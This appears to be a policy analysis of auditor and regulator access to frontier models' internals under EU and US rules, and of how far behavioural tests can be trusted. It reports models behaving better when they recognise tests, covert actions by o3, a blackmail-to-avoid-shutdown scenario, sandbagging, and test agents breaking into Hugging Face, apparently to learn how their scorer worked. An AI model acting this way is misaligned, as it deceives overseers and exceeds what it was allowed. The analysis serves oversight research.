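Feakins and colleagues criticize most AI safety cases for starting only once the model is finished. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that tests are only part of the evidence. Their own outline of a safety case covers CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment (when a model only appears to share its developers' aims), with controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. A safety case of this kind would include the result for Model M along with evidence about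 what went into the model's training data and how the developer would respond if sandbagging appeared after release.

They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Vague claims make this easy. An auditor who spent an afternoon with Model M could truthfully report finding no evidence of deliberate underperformance. Brundage and colleagues offer a better sample conclusion for a basic audit, because it states how much time and what access the auditors had. In their example, auditors with three weeks of API access (through a software interface to the model) found no evidence that a system "can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". But unless the report defines "reliably" and "novel", a developer could dismiss a successful attack as unreliable or familiar.

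Disclosure rules may not help much if developers choose the definitions. Developers can follow the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. In an opinion piece, Martino Lena argues that the Code lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it, so they can comply while disclosing little. She acknowledges that parts of the Code require justifications. But a developer could justify its criteria at length without giving an auditor anything to test.

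A detailed safety case can also fail to inform the person who makes the decision. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could not establish whether anyone had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or whether it was only a research exercise. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a coherent safety case that no one properly understands. They propose that decision-makers state what they understand, what they do not and whether the gap matters, and that others test them on it. For Model M, a tester might ask the executive approving the release what would follow if the probe had missed a sandbagging model. Barrett and colleagues have devised such tests but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

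Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest narrowing the claim when the evidence cannot support it. A developer that will not let even a confidential reviewer see its evidence could still mention the result as background, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. Model M's developer might then say, "We looked for one sign of sandbagging on 200 questions and did not find it." This is a much weaker claim than the developer wanted to make, but readers would know what the search covered.

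## What current laws let auditors and regulators see

To test the claim about Model M, an auditor has to read M's activations and then suppress one direction in them. The European Commission can demand enough access to do this, but no rule requires it to examine a model's internals. Under American rules, access depends more on what developers publish or agree to show.

### What the European Commission can demand

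The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". The stricter rules are meant for the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models and has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

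The AI Office normally starts by requesting documents. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 lets the Commission ask a provider for documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

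According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", a list that does not mention weights or activations. The Commission added details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Under Article 2 of that regulation, access may include the weights, the computers that host the model, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". It can extend to everything the provider's own employees can access, or further. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging when necessary to keep the evaluation confidential, so the provider might not learn which tests the evaluators ran.

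The regulation doesn't define "system state" or mention activations. A provider could argue that the phrase covers the memory and tools around a model but not its activations. This would matter little if the Commission also had the weights, because anyone who can run a model from its weights can record and change its activations.

These rules allow the Commission to inspect a model's internals but don't require it to. The regulation lists what access "may include" and requires only that it suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could carry out a whole evaluation through an API. But once it has formally requested the weights, the provider must supply them by the deadline, without restrictions that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A provider might still challenge the request in court, arguing that Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. The words "further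 appropriate technical means" seem broad enough to defeat that argument, though a judge might disagree.

A model provider that refuses access risks a fine. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

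The European Commission's *Article 93* page describes what the Commission can do if an evaluation finds problems. The Commission can request safety measures if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, and it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. It can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there appears to be an infringement and waiting could cause serious damage.

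The Commission's power to request safety measures depends on an evaluation under Article 92. If an auditor working for the developer found signs of sandbagging in Model M, the Commission could not use this power based on that result alone, but it could treat the result as a reason to run its own evaluation. The public might never hear about the auditor's result or the Commission's evaluation, since neither Article 92 nor the July regulation requires the Commission to publish its evaluation findings.

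### What the Code of Practice offers outside evaluators

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their own models, including by adversarial testing such as red-teaming, and to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. It does not mention interpretability.

The Code of Practice is more specific. Companies don't have to sign it, but regulators will presume that those who follow it comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Appendix 3.4 of its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". (Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next token.) The teams should also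 be able to see the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, and use the version with the fewest safeguards. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories, with a few exceptions, to use independent outside evaluators too. Signatories must give these evaluators adequate access on the same terms.

The Code does not guarantee outside evaluators access to a model's activations. Activations appear in a list introduced by "including", which the glossary defines as marking "the minimum required", but the phrase "as appropriate" qualifies that list. The appendix doesn't set out which risks or methods make activations appropriate, and it tells the developer to consider whether deeper access would endanger the model's security. In practice, the developer initially decides what access to give, and a developer that offers only an API can argue that it has complied.

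Appendix 3.2 requires tests that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, such as by sandbagging. An outside evaluator of Model M could reasonably argue that access to activations is appropriate because the claim under test is about an internal signal. The developer could answer that the same appendix suggests other ways to reduce the risk, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and more computing time, none of which requires interpreting the model's internals.

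The rest of the chapter gives the developer some support. *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the same text from the Future of Life Institute, lists question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies among its suggested evaluation methods. The list does not include interpretability, though it is not exhaustive. The Code lets companies use interpretability and sometimes gives evaluators grounds to ask for it, but does not require anyone to run a probe.

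A developer can also skip outside evaluation before release if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. When outside evaluators do take part, the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations.

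After a model's release, the Code's signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought if there is one, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code doesn't promise these evaluators activations or gradients, but it protects their right to publish more clearly than it does before release. A developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't hold up their findings for more than 30 business days.

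The AI Office can at least find out what access evaluators received. Before selling a model, a signatory must prepare a report for the Office that includes the relevant test results and describes the access it gave to its own teams and to outsiders. If outsiders got only an API, the Office should be able to see that and ask why. The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but the Code does not require recorded activations. The Office receives the report almost unredacted, and the public gets a summary if one is necessary.

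The developer is also the first to decide what a bad result means. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, which they must justify, and promise not to proceed with a model that fails those criteria. If a model fails, they must add safeguards, restrict it or withdraw it. If probes showed that Model M was sandbagging, its developer would have to decide whether this made the risk unacceptable, and the AI Office could later dispute that decision.

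### The right to an explanation

The AI Act's duties to explain individual decisions are part of its separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The makers of such systems must keep the technical documentation listed in Annex IV for the authorities, including the system's "general logic", its main design choices and what it is meant to optimise. The EU has postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit.

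Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affected them. They must ask the organisation that used the system. A bank that refuses someone a loan may have bought the software from another company and have no access to the model's weights. The bank could probably still satisfy the article by explaining which information the software considered, what score it gave and how much an employee relied on that score.

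Neither provision calls for an examination of activations, so neither gives an auditor of a frontier model much to work with.

### Disclosure and voluntary access in the United States

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The model report must state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The state can seek financial penalties from a developer that breaks these rules. But the Act does not require an outside audit or give officials the right to examine a model.

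*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the general approach. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report argues that this produces evidence for later policy without fixing rules too early. It also acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system. The gap is considerable for audits of model internals, because an official who reads that a developer's probes found no deception has no power under SB 53 to rerun them.

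Singer and colleagues add that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 2025 version of SB 813, another Californian proposal, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. This would have given developers a reason to open their models to inspectors without requiring them to.

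In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which tells a group led by the National Security Agency to design a scheme under which developers let the government examine models for up to thirty days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticises the scheme's secrecy. The White House has said it will not publish the framework, so developers cannot tell in advance which models it covers, and the public cannot tell whether officials look at weights and activations or only at outputs. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that some review before release is reasonable, but she wants public criteria, a fixed time limit and a way for developers to appeal.

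Participation is voluntary because an executive order can't create a new legal duty unless a statute already provides the power. But De Mooy suspects that companies cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. She recounts that, during the same period, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. A bill before Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would establish independent audits and security testing in statute.

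The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, also provides for outside auditors, along with internal controls and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that denied its auditor access to the weights would not break the law.

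| Rule | Who may examine the model | Does it mention internals? | Is access compulsory? | What becomes public | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92, with the July 2026 regulation | The Commission or its experts | Weights yes, activations only by implication | Yes, once the Commission requests it | Nothing has to | Safety measures, restriction or recall |
| Code of Practice, before release | The developer's team and outside evaluators | Activations, gradients and logits, "as appropriate" | Signatories promise adequate access | A summary, where necessary | The developer must not proceed until it judges the risk acceptable |
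| Code of Practice, after release | Outside evaluators | Chain of thought, but not activations | Signatories promise adequate access | Whatever the evaluators publish | The developer may have to reassess the risk |
| SB 53 | Nobody gains a right to | No | No | The developer's safety framework and model reports | No automatic restriction on the model |
| Executive Order 14409 | A group led by the National Security Agency | Unknown, because the framework is secret | No | Nothing has to | Unknown |

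### How the Commission has used its powers so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

Lawyers' accounts of the requests differ. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and calls such requests legally binding. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a provider's representative, dates them to 24 August and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq says that under the Act's rules for AI systems, companies need not answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. It is unclear whether the same applies to model providers. If it does, they may not have been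 obliged to answer the August requests.

The AI Office then turned to incidents in which AI agents had attacked other organisations. In the best-known case, more than 700 agents running on OpenAI models were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

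Virkkunen also said that the AI Act obliges companies with very capable models to have outside experts test them. The explicit requirement, which has exceptions, is in the Code, not in Article 55 of the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, so the difference may not matter for them, but a company that has not signed could dispute the obligation.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that one of the Commission's November questions was about claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This is relevant to interpretability because the case for examining a model's activations gets stronger if its written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what it is doing. But the Commission asked for information about the problem, and none of the reported steps involved access to a model under Article 92.

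Some people want the Commission to go further. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders in a letter to use every available power, from evaluations to fines. They argued that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to check those declarations. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. Such teams could in principle examine models much earlier than evaluators who start after a product is on sale.

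*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act extends to the incidents, and that some believe it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told journalists that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests that this broad interpretation could lead to the first court battles over the Act.

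Even if the Commission wins, according to the official it could not use the Act to demand the weights of a model that was still in testing and had harmed nobody, although the Code asks signatories to assess a model before they sell it. Examining the model's internals might be most useful at that stage, because the developer could still retrain the model or decide not to release it.

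## Why regulators test behaviour, and when that is not enough

None of these rules requires anyone to examine a model's internals, so most of what regulators know about frontier models comes from behavioural evaluations. There are at least five plausible reasons for this. Some would still apply if interpretability were far better, while others reflect which methods and organisations happened to come first.

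### The case for testing behaviour

Developers and regulators usually define danger by what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model, has one threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached only the lower threshold, though this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. A probe could not have shown which threshold the model had reached, since a model may represent a great deal about toxins without being able to guide anyone through making one. This reason for testing behaviour will last, because models cause harm through their behaviour. But it applies better to capabilities than to dispositions. To learn whether a model would deceive its developers when nobody is checking, a tester has to hide the fact that it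 is being checked.

Behavioural tests also run through an ordinary interface, which keeps the weights safe. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get no deeper access than this. They add that even the probabilities of possible next tokens can help someone work out a model's size and architecture. Interpretability tools could share some of this security advantage if developers built secure interfaces that run them without releasing the weights. But some of the technology is still too slow and cumbersome for reliable use at scale, and sending prompts will probably always be simpler.

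Officials can understand a test score, and evaluators can ask every company's model the same questions. Internal measurements are much harder to compare. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a separate activation verbaliser for each of three Claude models, and they warn against reading the results as a controlled comparison. Such comparisons may well remain difficult, because two models can represent the same information differently. However, behavioural scores are less comparable than they look if only one of the models recognises the test and behaves better as a result.

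Evaluators' head start in behavioural testing is an accident. People who get only black-box access become good at black-box tests, and developers can then treat those tests as normal practice. Short deadlines make this worse. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is little time to build and check a probe. Despite the head start, there was still no standard for a rigorous audit in September 2026, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

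Finally, no internal measurement has an accepted pass mark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that finding signs of evaluation awareness in 20 per cent of transcripts does not mean the model thought it was being tested 20 per cent of the time. Researchers could make such measurements more useful by trying them on many models with known properties. But nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so part of the problem may remain. Behavioural tests have a milder version of this problem, as Anthropic's difficulty with its higher weapons threshold shows.

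### What o3 did when its reasoning changed

The main weakness of behavioural tests is evaluation awareness. If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, it will look safer in the test than it is in use.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes Apollo and OpenAI's experiment on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions, concealing something it was doing. When they removed remarks about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The starting rates differ, presumably because the researchers could remove remarks only from reasoning that already contained them.

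This is good evidence of causation, because the researchers changed the remarks rather than only comparing transcripts with and without them. It is less certain how much of the effect came from recognising the test, because deleting a sentence may leave the recognition in place and an edit can disturb the rest of the reasoning. Apollo also has an interest in the conclusion, since it is arguing for deeper access for evaluators like itself.

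The experiment did not involve interpretability, so evaluators could repeat it without access to the model's activations if the developer let them edit the chain of thought. But if the model recognises a test without writing that down, evaluators have nothing to delete. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer supposed employees of AI labs more cautiously. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that this was no longer visible in newer ones.

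### Recognition that the model does not mention

Most measurements of unspoken awareness come from Anthropic. Anthropic ran automated audits of Claude Mythos Preview, in which another AI model led it through invented scenarios. The researchers discarded transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned evaluation or monitoring. They then used a verbaliser to describe Mythos Preview's activation at the start of each reply, and asked a language model whether the description referred to a test.

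The model showed no sign of awareness in 83.0 per cent of its turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4 per cent and awareness in 7.6 per cent. Apollo Research reports rates of 6.5 per cent for unverbalised awareness and 0.8 per cent for verbalised awareness, so someone reading only the transcripts would have missed most of it. As a control, Anthropic examined 465 transcripts of its coding tool in use inside the company. Only seven of about 2,700 turns showed unverbalised awareness, and none showed verbalised awareness. Everyday coding is a lenient control, though, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

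In one scenario the model played a shopping assistant for a darknet market and refused to buy weapons-grade uranium. Its written reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation as if the danger were real, but the verbaliser's descriptions included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". Someone who read only the transcript might expect the model to refuse a real buyer too, but it may have refused partly because it recognised a test.

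These rates are rough. Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a critique of a later Anthropic report, adds that when evaluators come largely from one model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to a verbaliser, because it starts as a copy of the model it describes.

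Anthropic also counted Claude Opus 4.6 as aware of being tested in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of whether it does destructive things while coding, such as deleting important files, although the model never mentioned a test in them. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and below 1 per cent on real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of even one token referred to a test. These figures are not comparable with the 6.5 per cent for Mythos Preview, which is a share of turns rather than transcripts.

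The method can also miss awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, it found less awareness than the model expressed in its own words, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom fell near the relevant passage. But on all six tests the researchers tried, the measured rate correctly rose when they steered Opus 4.6 towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. The method is more reliable for comparing two tests than for measuring how often a model recognises either as a test.

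Later models have not become less aware that they are being tested. Anthropic calls the rates of this awareness in Mythos 5 significant and says that the model does not always verbalise it. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalises this awareness much more than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* predicted that future Opus models would recognise tests better but mention it less. However, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 mentioned it more than Opus 4.7 or Mythos, although one set of audit data suggested the opposite.

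### Suppressing the awareness

How often a model recognises that it is being tested matters little if it would have behaved the same way anyway. To check whether this awareness changed behaviour, Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from the concepts of being in a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when unobserved. As a control, it also steered the model with vectors from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

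Steering against the three concepts made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. Cooperation with people trying to misuse it increased the most. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with the steering, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 did without it. Anthropic likewise says that awareness of being tested has had only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour so far.

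Another possible explanation for the increase in misuse is that the steering made the model less likely to suspect users as well as tests, and so removed some caution that it would have in real use. The control vectors cannot rule this out, because they show only that arbitrary disturbances to the model do not have the same effect.

longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a second-hand summary, reports that suppressing Opus 4.7's awareness of being tested increased deception more than it did in earlier models, and that Anthropic had not fully resolved the finding before release. Outsiders can run such experiments when a model's weights are public. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, along a direction that separates tests from deployment changed its behaviour on three tasks, while steering it along matched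 random vectors did not. The steering also made the model modestly less accurate in general, so evaluators should check whether a change in behaviour comes only from this loss of accuracy.

A simple calculation gives some idea of how misleading a test could be. Let a be the share of trials in which the model recognises the test, and q the rate at which it misbehaves when it does not. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises the test, the measured rate r is (1 − a)q, so

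q = r / (1 − a).

When a is 7.6 per cent, the true rate is only about 8 per cent higher than the measured rate. Anthropic also counted by separate conversation and found some unverbalised awareness in 28.7 per cent of them. With that figure for a, the true rate is about 40 per cent higher than the measured rate. If a were 90 per cent, the true rate would be ten times the measured rate.

The formula assumes that the trials in which the model recognises the test are otherwise like the rest, and they may not be. Mythos Preview was especially likely to recognise the test in scenarios about resisting shutdown, acting with great autonomy and discovering dangerous information, which are close to what people worried about losing control of AI most want to test. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's alignment scores on these scenarios, which is mildly reassuring. But if the model recognised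 nearly all of them as tests, a model that behaves well only when tested would also score well.

### Making tests realistic and watching real use

A regulator could respond by asking for tests that are harder to recognise and by monitoring models after release, neither of which requires reading activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to seem more natural. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic relied on trial use inside the company and on simulated environments that it believed the model could not tell from real ones, and the results looked good.

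It is hard to know whether a realistic test has worked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a measurement of the model's internals to show that their rewriting helped. Without such a measurement, an evaluator could ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. This is easy and may often work, but the question can prompt the model to notice clues it had missed, and a deceptive model could lie.

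Watching real use avoids the problem of realism. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt replied that sampling conversations does not let anyone anticipate new problems. Sampling is a good way to find frequent, minor failures that a developer can fix, but not rare ones that do irreversible damage the first time they happen.

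Some harm also happens before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" rather than "very low". Its August 2026 Risk Report discussed the change, which Anthropic attributes to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The models' behaviour was informative in these cases, but only after the incidents had happened.

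### When to look inside

Behavioural testing is enough when it finds a dangerous capability. If a model gives a tester working instructions for a weapon, it has that capability whether or not it recognised the test, and no analysis of its activations should overturn that finding. Behavioural testing is also enough when a mistaken pass would be easy to correct, for example when a company wants to know how often its customer-service assistant gets prices wrong.

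Examining a model's internals is useful when a test result is reassuring but the model might have produced it because it recognised the test. Evaluators can then compare how often internal signs of test awareness appear during the test and in real use. If they appear far more often during the test, evaluators should redesign it before relying on the score. If the rates are similar, evaluators have somewhat more reason to trust the result, but the internal evidence alone cannot show that the model is safe.

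Behavioural tests and interpretability checks are both necessary when a reassuring result would permit a release that could cause severe and irreversible harm. This covers most claims that a frontier model will not deceive its developers or escape their control, and claims such as Model M's that a low score on a dangerous task is genuine. Apollo Research would go further and give evaluators access to activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect awareness or sandbagging. The effects in Mythos Preview are too modest to justify that for every test, but their modest size is a weak reason to skip the check when a mistake could be catastrophic. Evaluators should run the behavioural test normally, then with awareness suppressed, and then with control vectors. If the model looks more dangerous only when awareness is suppressed, they should base the release decision on that worse result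 until someone can explain the difference.

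## Getting access to a model's internals

An outside evaluator who wants to test a model with its awareness suppressed needs the developer's permission to change its activations. Developers have seldom let outsiders even read activations. When Casper and colleagues argued in early 2024 that black-box access was insufficient, they knew of no outside audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone beyond queries and limited documentation. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

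Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the gradients of an open model, then trying the attacks on the closed ones. An auditor with the closed model's own gradients could search for its weaknesses directly. Auditors with only black-box access also can't study a model separately from the filters around it, and a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

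Their main interpretability example, testing whether a model panders to users' political views, is less convincing. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than sample conversations. But a capable model will almost always represent what a user has just told it, so the test would rarely provide that evidence. The auditor would still need to steer the model's activations to find out whether it uses the information.

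### Model access, information and time

"White-box access" is only part of what an auditor needs. Charnock and colleagues treat three things separately: what the auditor can do with the model, what the developer tells the auditor, and how long the auditor has. They then combine these into three access levels, each including everything in the previous one.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model access** | Queries, chain of thought, copies saved during training (checkpoints), a version without refusal training, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data, output probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens | Reading and changing activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the auditor defines |
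| **Information** | System prompt, tools, topics excluded from training, brief statements about internal tests | Settings used in deployment, a detailed account of the developer's test methods | Detailed breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and transcripts |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Might suit** | A minor update or low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |
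| **Proposed match in the Code of Practice** | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

Charnock and colleagues' general classification counts reading activations as grey-box access, but their list for AL2 leaves activations out. An auditor whose contract specifies only "AL2" could end up able to fine-tune the model but not to run a probe on it, so it is safer to name activations in the contract.

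Charnock and colleagues match the access levels to the Code using their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that the text allows others. They treat AL1 as best practice largely because developers already seem to provide it. They place AL3 beyond the state of the art because, as of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. An awkward consequence is that a request for activations looks more unusual the less access developers have given in the past. However, they also say that developers may provide activations to reduce the risk of undetected sandbagging, which would help an auditor of Model M.

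That auditor would need AL3's model access, but the information it needs is mostly the system prompt, the tools and an account of how the developer ran its capability tests, all of which AL2 covers. More information can't always make up for limited model access, though. Charnock and colleagues note that a backdoor may be very hard to find through queries alone, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset.

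### What an assurance level adds

Brundage and colleagues instead grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the first of their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which is the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and consider risks across the company. Auditors make even fewer assumptions at the higher levels, and at AAL-4 they verify continuously and can rule out any material deception by the company.

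Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-3 and AAL-4 as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". At AAL-4, an auditor would have to establish, without relying on the company's staff or computers, that the company had not substituted a better-behaved model, edited its logs or hidden a training run. They call for research into making companies easier to audit, and for many more auditors, with credible oversight of their work.

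Deep access to a model does not guarantee a high assurance level, because the auditor may still have to rely on the company's claim that this is the model in use.

### Options between a chat window and a copy of the weights

Auditors can use most interpretability methods without taking the weights away. What they can do depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | What it permits | What the auditor may still lack |
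|---|---|---|
| An interface that returns activations | Training and running probes; training sparse autoencoders, given enough data | Evidence that the model uses what a probe reads; circuit diagrams, which usually need gradients |
| An endpoint that applies steering | Comparing behaviour with and without a vector, and with random vectors | A way to find the right vector |
| Fine-tuning on request | Drawing out hidden abilities | Any view of the mechanism |
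| A mock model for writing tests, which then run on the real one | Any method the auditor can write as a program | Freedom to explore the real model |
| Embedded assessment | Potentially everything the developer's researchers can do | Whatever the terms exclude |

An activation verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, so an outside auditor would probably have to use one that the developer had trained, or train one inside the developer's systems.

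For Model M, an auditor needs the first two arrangements together. If the developer offered only the steering endpoint, the developer would have to supply the direction associated with deliberate failure, and a direction that did nothing would make M look honest. The auditor could check the direction by fine-tuning a copy of M to underperform on purpose, then testing whether suppressing the direction restored the copy's score. If it didn't, seeing no improvement in the original M would be weak evidence that M was honest.

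Casper and colleagues describe the mock-model arrangement from earlier work, in which auditors develop their tests with complete access to a stand-in for the model and its data. This suits a test that the auditor has fully specified in advance, as with Model M, but is less suited to an open-ended search, because an auditor who finds something odd will want to try something else straight away.

### The Hugging Face investigation

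Outsiders had much less access than this when they investigated OpenAI's agents after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, documented the incident with Redwood Research, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Three researchers reportedly had six days to answer seven questions agreed with OpenAI. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact their report.

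In Charnock and colleagues' terms, the investigators had information about what had happened but lacked even black-box access to the main model. They also had less than a third of the time suggested for an ordinary evaluation. That can be enough to reconstruct events. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and an investigator can establish that from records.

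METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Records provide only limited evidence of motive. If the investigators had been able to query the model, they could have put it back in a similar situation, changed the scoring and seen whether it attacked again. With access to its activations, they could have looked for signs of a motive that the agents had not written down. The fixed questions and the redactions also limit such a report, because readers can't easily tell what the investigators would otherwise have asked or published.

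Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the same incident to argue for placing outside evaluators inside the company before a model is finished. The attack happened well before then, so an evaluator who saw only the final version could not have caught it. Apollo wants to do this kind of work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

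### Embedded assessors at Anthropic

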